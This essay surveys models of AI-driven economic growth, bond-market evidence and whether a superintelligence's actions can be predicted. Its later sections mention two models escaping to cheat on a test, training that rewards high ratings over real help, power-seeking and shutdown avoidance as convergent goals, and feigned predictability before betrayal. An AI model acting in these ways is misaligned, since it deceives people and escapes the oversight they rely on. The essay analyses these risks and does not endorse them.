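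Two 2026 studies of programmers show how a large gain in coding output can lead to a smaller gain in finished software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Code changes per developer doubled, and the share later reversed did not rise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity*.

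Those two percentages would be consistent if writing code had been about 36 per cent of the work behind a release and the rest had not sped up. Even instant coding would then increase releases by only 56 per cent.

### Weak links

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, built the standard model of this problem for a whole economy. They treat AI as the latest stage of an automation that began with steam, and start from an earlier model by the economist Joseph Zeira. Producing anything takes many tasks. People do each task until somebody invents a machine for it, and capital does it from then on. If machines do a share α of the tasks, output is

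Y = A K^α L^(1 − α)

where K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. In the long run, output per person grows at g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of A. If g is 1 per cent, growth is 1.5 per cent a year when machines do a third of the tasks, 2 per cent when they do half and 10 per cent when they do nine-tenths.

This model predicts that a century and a half of automation would have accelerated growth and raised capital's share of income, which equals α. But American growth stayed near 2 per cent a year, and capital's share hardly moved for most of the twentieth century.

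Aghion and colleagues therefore assume that tasks are poor substitutes for one another:

Y = A [∫ X_i^((σ − 1)/σ) di]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here X_i is the amount of task i, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like the wheels and frame of a bicycle. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the scarce ones limit output even when the others cost nothing.

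As machines make some tasks cheap, spending shifts to the tasks that people still do. The economist William Baumol noticed this in live music. Performing a string quartet takes as many players and as much time as it did two centuries ago, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. In the model, automating new tasks raises capital's share of income, while cheaper machines lower it. The two effects can cancel out, which would explain why capital's and labor's shares of income and the growth rate stayed steady.

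Economists call the slow tasks weak links. Jones illustrates the idea with computers in *AI and Our Economic Future*. People now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive.

Suppose that making a product takes 100 hours of work, that AI does 90 hours of that work instantly, and that nothing can shorten the other 10. Output can then rise at most tenfold. Achieving the full increase requires the people whose tasks AI took over to move to the remaining tasks. If none of them can, and the tasks combine in fixed proportions, output doesn't rise at all.

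A tenfold rise would still be enormous. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year takes almost nine years to grow tenfold, so weak links of this size could allow most of a decade of explosive growth before stopping it. The limit also depends heavily on the size of the slow part. If AI made 99 of the 100 hours instant, output could rise a hundredfold.

### When tasks can replace one another, and when none are left

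The tenfold limit assumes fixed proportions. If cheap tasks can partly replace expensive ones, people will use more of what AI does well. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a formula for the effect. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of spending, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

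"Nothing else changes" means that the displaced workers produce nothing new. In the simplest case, labour originally did all the tasks. If the displaced workers can then move to the remaining tasks, the exponent becomes 1/(1 − σ). The table gives both results for s = 0.9.

| Elasticity σ | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to the slow tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | unchanged | 10 times |
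| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3 for most of their work. With that value, infinite productivity in tasks that make up a third of the US economy and roughly half of all paid labour would raise output by only 18 per cent. That figure is a poor guide to the long run, because it is calculated as if the people who used to do those tasks never worked again.

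The limit disappears if machines eventually do every task. Jones and Tonetti simulate three cases, in which machines take over all tasks by some date, approach that point without reaching it, or never learn to do about 3 per cent of them. Machines also help to produce ideas, so automation speeds up further automation. They then run the model at two speeds:

- If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than under constant growth.
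- If machines improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

At the slower speed, all three cases look the same for 75 years, so no one could tell from economic data in that period which case applied. Growth then explodes in the first case, while in the third it eventually falls towards 0.5 per cent a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work.

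The historical part of the study has a serious weakness, which the study acknowledges. It relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks machines took over each year, a measurement the study calls "heroic". Its main estimate is that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The forecast of 2.5 per cent growth uses the 3.6-point figure, so it is much less reliable than it looks.

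Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes a different objection, which is that the slow growth in the model comes almost entirely from σ, and σ stops mattering once none of the weak links is human labour. It argues that forecasters should therefore concentrate on how fast machines are taking over tasks, and especially on when general-purpose robots will arrive. This seems right, although some tasks may stay slow however many people or robots are available, such as a clinical trial that follows patients for five years.

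### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) looked for signs in US economic data of an approaching singularity, which he defined as growth of more than 20 per cent a year. His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital" (computers, software and the like). If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, information capital gradually takes over production, and growth rises without limit. In his example, with an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital improving by 10 per cent a year, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also rise rapidly, even though labour's share of income falls towards zero.

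A revised version from January 2017 reports six tests of whether this had begun.

| Test | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capital substitutes easily for labour (elasticity above 1) | Close to 1, and not reliably different from it | Ambiguous |
| 2. Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1 per cent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| 3. Capital's share of income is rising | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but the critical level is about a century away |
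| 4. Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| 5. Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Rising, though the share of computing equipment had slipped | Positive, but more than a century away |
| 6. Poor measurement is hiding fast productivity growth | Industries that use information technology showed no broad speed-up | Negative |

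He also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods whose prices were falling fastest, which would raise overall growth. Across 89 spending categories since 1929, they had shifted slightly away from these goods, which reduced growth by around 0.1 per cent a year.

Nordhaus published the final version in 2021 and still concluded that a singularity was not near. Data from 2026 would change the third test most. According to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, employee pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. These figures strengthen the test's positive result but do not show that AI is responsible. Nordhaus warned that a rising capital share can have other causes, including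 housing and mismeasurement.

The tests are better at detecting a singularity under way than at ruling out a future one. The century-long waits come from extending slow trends in a straight line, which assumes that the trends will not accelerate. The first test has a deeper problem, because economists measure how well capital replaces labour using machines that cannot do many tasks at all. In the model Jones and Tonetti use, tasks substitute for one another very poorly, yet growth still explodes once machines can do all of them. A low elasticity of substitution in the past therefore does not rule out a later singularity.

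### Arguments about growth of 30 per cent a year

Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity over the next decade already differ widely. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Aghion and Bunel, who questioned some of his data choices, estimated 0.7 points. The debate about explosive growth concerns a much larger increase, to about ten times today's growth rate.

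Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, assess a dozen arguments about whether AI could cause explosive growth, three in favour and nine against. The first argument in favour is that AI workers could restore a feedback loop that may have driven growth before 1900, in which more output led to more inventors. The second is that the AI workforce could expand very quickly. Suppose that a machine costs $50,000 and does work worth $50,000 a year. If owners reinvest 40 per cent of that in new machines, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year, the number of machines grows by 30 per cent a year without any new inventions. The third argument is that automating many tasks within a few years would produce a large one-off gain in a short time, as in the tenfold example.

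The arguments against explosive growth include regulation, slow automation, bottlenecks in production, and failure to make AI systems do what people want. Fixed inputs, such as land, and physical limits on energy may also constrain growth. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that critics rarely calculate how much growth these limits would allow. At 30 per cent a year, output grows a hundredfold in under 18 years. If energy use grew just as much, it would reach roughly 2,000 terawatts, a few per cent of the sunlight that reaches the ground. The physical limits on energy would therefore allow nearly two decades of such growth, though it is unclear whether anyone could build the power supply in time.

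The reinvestment example also has a weakness, because a machine's work keeps its price only while production has enough of everything else it needs. If machines multiply but the capacity to do scarce tasks does not, the next machine adds much less than $50,000 a year. These weak links are probably the best argument against explosive growth, because they could slow it well before land or sunlight ran short.

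Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They warn against confidence in that estimate, partly because it requires applying models to an economy far outside the conditions in which they have been tested.

More recent work has narrowed the disagreement to the speed of automation. The simulation by Davidson, Halperin, Anton Korinek and colleagues reached a singularity within six years of fully automating software research. Jones and Tonetti also find that full automation leads to an explosion, but in their faster scenario it takes until about 2060. They start from the historical pace of automation and assume that new ideas become much harder to find. Neither model establishes when machines will be able to do the last essential tasks.

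### What interest rates would show

If many investors expected explosive growth, their behaviour should already reveal it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose looking at long-term real interest rates, which are interest rates after subtracting inflation. People who expect to be far richer later have less reason to save now, and people who expect to die soon have less reason too. Lenders would then demand a higher return in either case. A common textbook formula, with a term added for extinction, is

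r = ρ + γg + p

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and p is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1 per cent, γ at 1, growth of 2 per cent and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3 per cent. Growth of 30 per cent would raise it to 31 per cent, and a 10 per cent yearly chance of extinction would add another 10 percentage points.

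Chow and colleagues support the link between growth and interest rates with data from inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where higher real rates have tended to precede faster growth. They also use surveys of inflation forecasts covering 89 countries. They consider share prices a worse guide because fast growth would raise both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them, and extinction would make shares worthless.

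The test works well if investors are nearly certain of explosive growth, but badly if they think it is merely possible. Suppose they see a 10 per cent chance of ten years of 30 per cent growth and otherwise expect 2 per cent. With the same ρ and γ, the ten-year real rate is about 4 per cent, only one point higher than with no such chance. If the chance is 50 per cent, the rate is about 9 per cent. A 10 per cent chance has little effect because a bond pays the same in both futures, and people who had become very rich would place little value on the payment. The bond's price therefore depends mainly on the ordinary future. A 10 per cent chance of explosive growth can lower the price by at most a tenth, which raises the rate by about one percentage point a year over ten years.

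Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can mean new goods as well as more of the same ones. If AI made it possible to buy, say, thirty extra years of healthy life, a dollar in the future might be worth more to people than a dollar today, and they would save more. Greater uncertainty could also make people save more as a precaution. The formula leaves out both possibilities, so falling interest rates would not prove that investors expected little from AI.

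### What bond markets show now

When Chow and colleagues first made the argument in January 2023, real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within those decades or markets were badly wrong. Real rates have since risen. On 3 December 2026, the US government's ten-year inflation-linked bonds yielded 2.95 per cent above inflation (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). In August, 30-year real yields were around 3 per cent, close to their highest in 18 years.

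These rates are far below what they would be if people confidently expected explosive growth or extinction within ten years. But estimates of the neutral real rate, the level expected once temporary shocks have passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. A 10 per cent chance of such an outcome would add roughly that much, though whether AI caused the rise is an open question.

The rise in yields has many other possible causes. Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, argues from data on US saving and investment that the government's budget deficit is the main one. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) points to jumps in real yields after new tariffs and the start of the US–Iran war. AI can also raise rates without anyone expecting it to transform the economy. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be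 next risk for markets*, reports that large technology companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, double the total for all of 2025, and were competing with governments for lenders. Strategists at the bank ING, however, attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly because investors expected faster growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026).

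Researchers have tried to separate these causes by studying how markets react to news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

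The fall in yields is the opposite of what the simple test predicts. Read literally, the standard model implies that an average release made investors expect slightly slower growth in consumption, or a lower chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. The gains from AI may go to wealthy people who save most of what they earn, or faster growth may make government debt safer and so more attractive. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* favours the second explanation, under which falling yields are a sign of optimism. The data are not enough to establish which of these explanations is right.

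Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, added up the changes in the neutral interest rate during three-day periods around AI news. The changes summed to a fall of between 0.23 and 0.35 percentage points. News about government budgets accounted for only about a fifth of the rate's overall rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle. These results don't support the idea that AI news pushed rates up, though the method would miss the effect of a belief that spread gradually between releases.

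Bond investors as a group probably do not confidently expect an explosion or a catastrophe in the next decade. They may still see a 5 or 10 per cent chance of one, and their forecast could be wrong.

### The economy in late 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, and Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026) attributes the government's upward revision partly to investment in AI. Building a data centre adds to output before any system inside it does useful work, so this figure is better evidence of spending on AI than of AI's effects.

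Productivity is a better measure of those effects. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the previous two years. According to Klein's *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (2026), output per hour rose by 3.6 per cent a year for about eight years during the last US productivity boom, which began in the mid-1990s, compared with 1.7 per cent a year before it. The figures for 2026 do not yet match that boom, let alone the threefold to fivefold increase that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal use to define transformative AI.

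The evidence on jobs is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found little sign that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. This suggests that a weak job market for young people explains part of the pattern elsewhere, though probably not the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs.

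### Do organisations set the pace?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence, partly because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They want institutions to reform, and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

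Data on adoption, profits and software releases so far support the view that economic change lags behind AI capability. The history of electricity also supports it, because electric machines were available decades before factories were ready to use them.

A good reply is that electric motors could not redesign factories, whereas sufficiently capable AI could do much of the work of planning a reorganisation, writing procedures and training staff. New firms could avoid having to reorganise by starting with AI and very few employees, then taking customers from firms that were slow to change. Nordhaus makes a similar point about AI and earlier technologies, using aircraft as an example. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, as earlier technologies did for many workers, but going from one to none removes the limit altogether. He also considers the common argument that innovation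 keeps creating new tasks for people. He observes that if machines take over the work of automating tasks, they might automate the new ones faster than innovation creates them.

AI companies may adopt new systems faster than other businesses because they are unusually willing to reorganise and their main product is software. Research could speed up greatly inside a few laboratories while most businesses were still working out how to use last year's models. In that case, slow adoption would delay the social effects of each system, but the systems that eventually spread would be far more capable than the ones people had prepared for.

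Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have the better evidence about the next few years. Reorganising a business takes open-ended judgement, which AI systems are still weak at, and much of the economy needs physical work that software cannot do. But their evidence comes from systems that still need people, and it becomes less relevant as that need declines. An early sign of this would be new firms with very few employees winning business from large established ones, which would show that AI could change the economy even if slow organisations did not change.

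## Whether the actions of minds smarter than ours can be predicted

Forecasts of AI capability and economic growth all depend on assumptions about who will make the important decisions. Up to now people have made them, and there is a long record of how people behave. If a superintelligence took over, forecasters would have no such record to work from. According to the event horizon thesis, they could not then predict anything. The usual argument for the thesis is sound, but it supports only a much weaker claim.

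### What Vinge's argument proves

Vinge encountered this problem as a young writer. He published a story about a chimpanzee with amplified intelligence but never wrote the sequel he had in mind, about the first amplified human. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter, quoted in *Vingean uncertainty*, that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

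The reasoning behind this can be set out in three steps:

1. Anyone who could always predict what a superintelligence would do could act as intelligently as it does, simply by doing whatever they predicted.
2. No human being can act as intelligently as a superintelligence.
3. Therefore no human being can always predict what a superintelligence will do.

The second premise is true by definition, and the conclusion follows. But the conclusion is only that we cannot always predict the exact actions of a smarter mind. We may still be able to predict some of them, and even when we cannot predict an action, we may be able to predict its result.

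Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that the argument works only for problems too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, an adult who knows the game can predict that a superintelligence will never lose. A reader's comment on the same page raises a harder objection, that anybody could in principle predict a chess program's next move by working through its calculations on paper.

A person could in principle predict a program's actions by working through its steps, but this is of little practical use. The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. A person who checked one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search, and over a thousand years for a three-minute move. A second computer running the same program can overcome this limit of speed, provided that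 no step involves chance. AI developers do something similar when they test a copy of a model before releasing it. But the copy predicts the original only as long as both receive the same inputs, and developers cannot know in advance all the inputs a model will receive after its release.

### Knowing who will win

Deep Blue's programmers could not have predicted its moves, but they knew that it would try to win and was good at winning. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty. When observers raise their estimate of a player's strength, they become less sure of its next move but more sure that it will win. Suppose a good club player gives each move Deep Blue actually makes a probability of one half. The chance of predicting all 40 of its moves in a game is about one in a trillion, but the club player can still be almost certain of losing.

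*Vingean uncertainty* describes a thought experiment in which an observer assigns a probability to every legal move before each of Deep Blue's moves. A second player, RandomBlue, chooses its moves at random, using those probabilities. The observer has the same expectations about either player's next move, but should expect to do far better against RandomBlue. A move that seemed very unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, Deep Blue has probably seen something good that the observer missed. So the observer's belief that Deep Blue is strong contains information that the move probabilities leave out. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out the rest, but no real observer has that much.

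Yudkowsky made the same point about people in *Belief in Intelligence*. A weak player who tries to guess Kasparov's next move will make the same guess for any other grandmaster in that position. But a weak player who believes Kasparov is the better player can still predict who will win, and that prediction can be tested.

Predicting the outcome is easier in chess than it would be with a superintelligence. Everyone knows what counts as winning at chess, but people might not know what a superintelligence was trying to achieve. A forecast of the result also leaves out everything the winner doesn't care about. Someone who knew that Deep Blue would win would still know almost nothing about what would happen to a particular pawn, and people might be in the pawn's position. And the forecast depends on one side being stronger. If two copies of Deep Blue play each other, an observer can't predict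 the winner or the moves.

### Bostrom's tracks

In his 1998 reply to Vinge, Bostrom called unpredictability a very strong claim, since it means not only that people know little about the world after superintelligence but that they could not know more. He offered some counterexamples and also warned that believing the claim would remove any reason to steer the outcome.

Bostrom's first example relies on physics. He expected a superintelligence to spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, crossing the Milky Way would take about 200,000 years. His second example relies on economics. If several independent superintelligences competed, some of their behaviour should follow from economic rationality, as a trader's does. This assumes that they would remain separate agents, which Vinge doubted. He thought that strongly superhuman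 minds would probably copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem. If so, it is unclear how much of economics would apply to them.

In Bostrom's third and most ambitious suggestion, a superintelligence with advanced technology would have great power to make the world fit its values, so those values would largely determine what the world became. He thought that only a small number of values were likely to be influential when people built the first superintelligence. Each defines an attractor, his term for the state of the world that best satisfies that value. Under his "track hypothesis", once events are on course for one attractor they will reach it, much as a ball released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. If the hypothesis is right, a forecaster can ignore most of the details along the way and ask only which track the world will take.

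The weakness of predicting a mind's actions from its values is that the forecaster has to know those values. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would share its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. He thought one could want only to turn matter into as many park benches as possible, but found it hard to imagine why anyone would build it. However, people can build a system with strange goals without meaning to, because different goals can earn the same rewards during training. A system that wants to help its users and one that wants high ratings from them will act alike until there is a way to get high ratings without helping. The two OpenAI models that escaped in July 2026 did so to cheat on a test, which was not something their creators valued.

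Knowing a superintelligence's values might not be enough to predict its actions either. Bostrom admitted that it could be very hard to calculate, for example, which arrangement of matter would contain the most pleasure. If rival groups built superintelligences with different values, a forecaster would also need to know who would win or what bargain they would strike. The hypothesis gives no dates. Its main value is practical because, unlike the event horizon thesis, it identifies something that people can influence before a superintelligence exists.

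Some people doubt that humans could understand such values, and compare us to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied in 1998 that goldfish fail because they seem incapable of abstract thought. People can think abstractly and already know a good deal about minds in general, so he saw little reason to expect concepts that nobody could explain to us. He may have underestimated how long the explanations would be. Bostrom accepted that people might never grasp what living in such a future would be like, but pointed out that they could still predict a lot about it.

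### Different goals with the same means

A forecaster who doesn't know a superintelligence's goals might still predict some of its behaviour, because many goals require the same means. Money is useful to both a charity and a criminal, and nearly any ambitious goal is easier to achieve with more energy, more computing power and no danger of being switched off. Bostrom later named this idea instrumental convergence, and his prediction of expansion into space depends on it. *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates it with an alien machine. An engineer who found superconducting cables inside could infer that they carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for.

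A simple example shows why this might hold for goals in general. An agent must choose between two doors. The first leads to a single outcome, and the second leads to a choice among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, the agent will take the second door three times out of four. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved similar results for a wide class of decision problems.

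Critics object that nobody picks an AI system's goals at random, and that training might produce goals that are rarely or always ambitious. The count also depends on how one divides up the outcomes. If the first door led to a garden and the agent could care where it sat, that door might have more outcomes than the second. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the idea in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Even with randomly selected desires, he found a tendency to leave less to chance, to preserve one's present desires and to keep more choices open, but he found no tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources. He concluded that the case for expecting a catastrophe was weak at best.

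Systems with limited goals are another exception. A system whose only goal is to finish a report by Friday has little reason to acquire a power station. Instrumental convergence is therefore a reasonable guide to agents with large, open-ended goals, but a forecaster first needs evidence that a system has such goals. Even then the prediction is vague, because "it will try to get more energy" could mean buying electricity, inventing a better solar panel or seizing a power grid.

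### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper made a more general argument against predicting the future, which doesn't mention superintelligence. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued against any theory, such as Marx's, that claims to foresee the course of history from its laws or patterns. *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts that by 1935 he had arguments that this was a poor method, but he came to believe only later that he had refuted it. His refutation was that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational methods, so nobody can predict the future course of history.

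*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outrun the food supply. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about producing food and controlling births. Popper supports the second premise by saying that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". He thought this convincing in itself, but later also gave a formal proof.

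Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the premise is true only because of how Popper defines future knowledge. If the term means what people will know later but don't know now, then by definition nobody knows it now. A professor could equally tell a class that they won't know some of the exam answers, because nobody can know the answers they don't know. The reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article accepts that in practice it is safe to assume people will discover things nobody has thought of, but the evidence for this comes from the history of science rather than from logic.

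People can also predict that something will be discovered without knowing its content. Some people in the early 1900s predicted television without knowing how to build one. That is enough for many forecasts. Television's effects on politics, for example, depended on what it could do and hardly at all on its circuits. Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, thinks future knowledge is largely inscrutable to us but accepts that people can sometimes foresee that science will solve a problem. He also describes a trade-off between detail and safety. A guess that a tree is 25 feet tall may easily be wrong, but a guess that it is between an inch and a hundred yards tall will not be.

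Popper's argument is strongest for discoveries that need concepts nobody has yet. In 1890, before the discovery of radioactivity, no one could have given a sensible probability for nuclear weapons. The argument is weak against forecasts that hold no matter what people discover, such as limits from well-tested physics. Popper allowed some social predictions, including economic forecasts of what will happen under stated conditions. *Popper vs macrohistory* (Sandberg, 2021) also considers where the critique goes too far.

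Popper's warning about trends is more useful to AI forecasters than his logical argument. Astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself. Societies are neither isolated nor repetitive. Popper held that a trend, unlike a law, can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change, so it needs an explanation before anyone relies on it. The failed population forecast for November 2026 supports the same conclusion.

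Popper's argument applied in 1857 as much as in 1957, so it doesn't make the arrival of superintelligence a special boundary. He meant it to apply to any predictor, human or not, so a superintelligence could not foresee its own discoveries either. But superintelligence would speed up discovery. If AI made a century's worth of discoveries in ten years, someone forecasting a decade ahead would face as much new knowledge as someone in 1926 trying to imagine 2026.

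### Chaos

Some obstacles to prediction would remain however intelligent the forecaster was. A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If an error of size e doubles every d days, and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches E, the forecast lasts for

T = d log₂(E/e)

days. Halving the starting error adds only d days, whatever the forecast's present length. In a weather model from the 1960s, errors doubled about every five days, which *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) identifies as the origin of the belief that weather forecasts cannot reach beyond about two weeks. With that doubling time, and two weeks as the present limit, longer forecasts would need the following improvements.

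| Length of forecast | How many times smaller the starting errors must be |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1 |
| 4 weeks | 7 |
| 8 weeks | 340 |
| 26 weeks | 13 billion |
| 52 weeks | 1.2 × 10²¹ |

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features of the atmosphere, such as a single cloud, grow faster than errors in large ones. Each improvement in the data therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving of the error added five days, the next two and a half, and so on, even perfect data would add no more than ten days in total.

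*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) uses chaos to argue that superintelligent machines might be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning. Its main example is a simple rule that squares a number and subtracts 1.9 every second. With a starting error of one part in ten billion, the forecast fails after 49 seconds, and data a million times better delays the failure only to 74 seconds. Measurements as fine as physics allows would extend the forecast only about threefold.

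The paper's arithmetic is right, but its conclusion is too strong. Chaos limits forecasts of details, but averages can stay predictable for much longer. Nobody can forecast the temperature in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. An agent that can act also has less need for long forecasts. A person balancing a broom on one hand cannot predict its position ten seconds ahead, but can keep it upright by correcting small errors as they appear. A superintelligence could know little more than people about next year's details and still be far better at getting what it wanted.

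The paper's own chess experiment supports the same conclusion. Stockfish searched 100 middlegame positions to different depths. Beyond about half a million positions searched, each further doubling changed its choice of move only about 5 per cent of the time. Even at that rate, a doubling would change at least one choice in 87 per cent of 40-move games, if the changes were independent. The paper itself estimates that a player who found a better move 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70 per cent of games.

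Even the two-week limit on weather forecasts is now disputed. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* reports skilful hindcasts (forecasts of past weather) to at least 33 days. The researchers used an AI weather model to adjust the starting data until the forecast matched what had happened. This shows that suitable starting data exist, at least for that model, but not that anyone could find them in advance.

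The model may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that very small errors grew too slowly in a leading AI weather model, so it lacked the butterfly effect, in which tiny disturbances grow into large ones. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024) argues that a good AI weather model should be chaotic, even though that limits how far ahead it can forecast. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) examines whether the missing effect is a feature or a defect. If it is a defect, the 33-day result may reflect the model's behavior more than the atmosphere's.

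### Missing shortcuts and clever opponents

Prediction is useful only if it is faster than waiting to see what happens. Astronomers can calculate an eclipse a century ahead without following the Moon through every orbit. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued in the 1980s that many other processes have no such shortcut, so the quickest way to learn the result is to go through every step. He called these processes computationally irreducible.

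Proving that a particular process has no shortcut is usually hard, but mathematicians have proved that no shortcut works for every process. Suppose a program called Oracle could quickly predict whether any other program would output yes or no. A programmer could then write a program called Rebel, which runs Oracle to predict Rebel's own output and then outputs the opposite. Oracle must be wrong about Rebel unless it is too slow for Rebel to get the prediction in time. No general method can therefore predict what every program will do in a million steps by using far fewer than a million steps.

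This limit applies to a superintelligence as much as to a person. But like Vinge's argument, it rules out only a method that works in every case, and particular cases may be easy. For example, we can know the result of a program that adds one to a number a million times without running it. Where there is no shortcut, a mind with faster computers can still reach the answer first.

An opponent can be unpredictable on purpose. Von Neumann worked out the standard example with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Sherlock Holmes is on a train to Dover to escape to the Continent, and his enemy Moriarty is following on another. Holmes can stay on to Dover or get off at Canterbury, the only stop on the way, and Moriarty will kill him if they choose the same station. If Holmes reasons his way to one station, Moriarty can follow the same reasoning and meet him there. Holmes can foresee that too,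 and so on without end.

The solution is for both men to choose at random. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave Moriarty 100 points for catching Holmes, minus 50 if Holmes escaped through Dover, and zero if Holmes got off at Canterbury while Moriarty went on. Holmes should then get off at Canterbury with a probability of 60 per cent, and Moriarty should go to Dover with the same probability. A clever opponent could exploit any other odds. A forecaster who knows the theory can predict these odds, but even a mind a thousand times as intelligent couldn't predict where either man will get off.

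Agents that want to cooperate, by contrast, have an incentive to be predictable. Drivers want others to know which side of the road they will use, and a business that wants customers to sign long contracts benefits from being predictable. A superintelligence that wanted people's trust would have reason to behave predictably, even if it planned to betray them later.

### Whether intelligence makes the world more predictable

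More intelligence could make some things easier to predict. A capable agent counteracts chance events that would interfere with its goals, just as a thermostat makes the temperature indoors easier to predict than the temperature outside. Good solutions to the same problem also tend to be similar. Airliners from rival manufacturers look alike because their designers face the same physics. A forecaster who understood a problem well might therefore guess roughly how a superintelligence would solve it.

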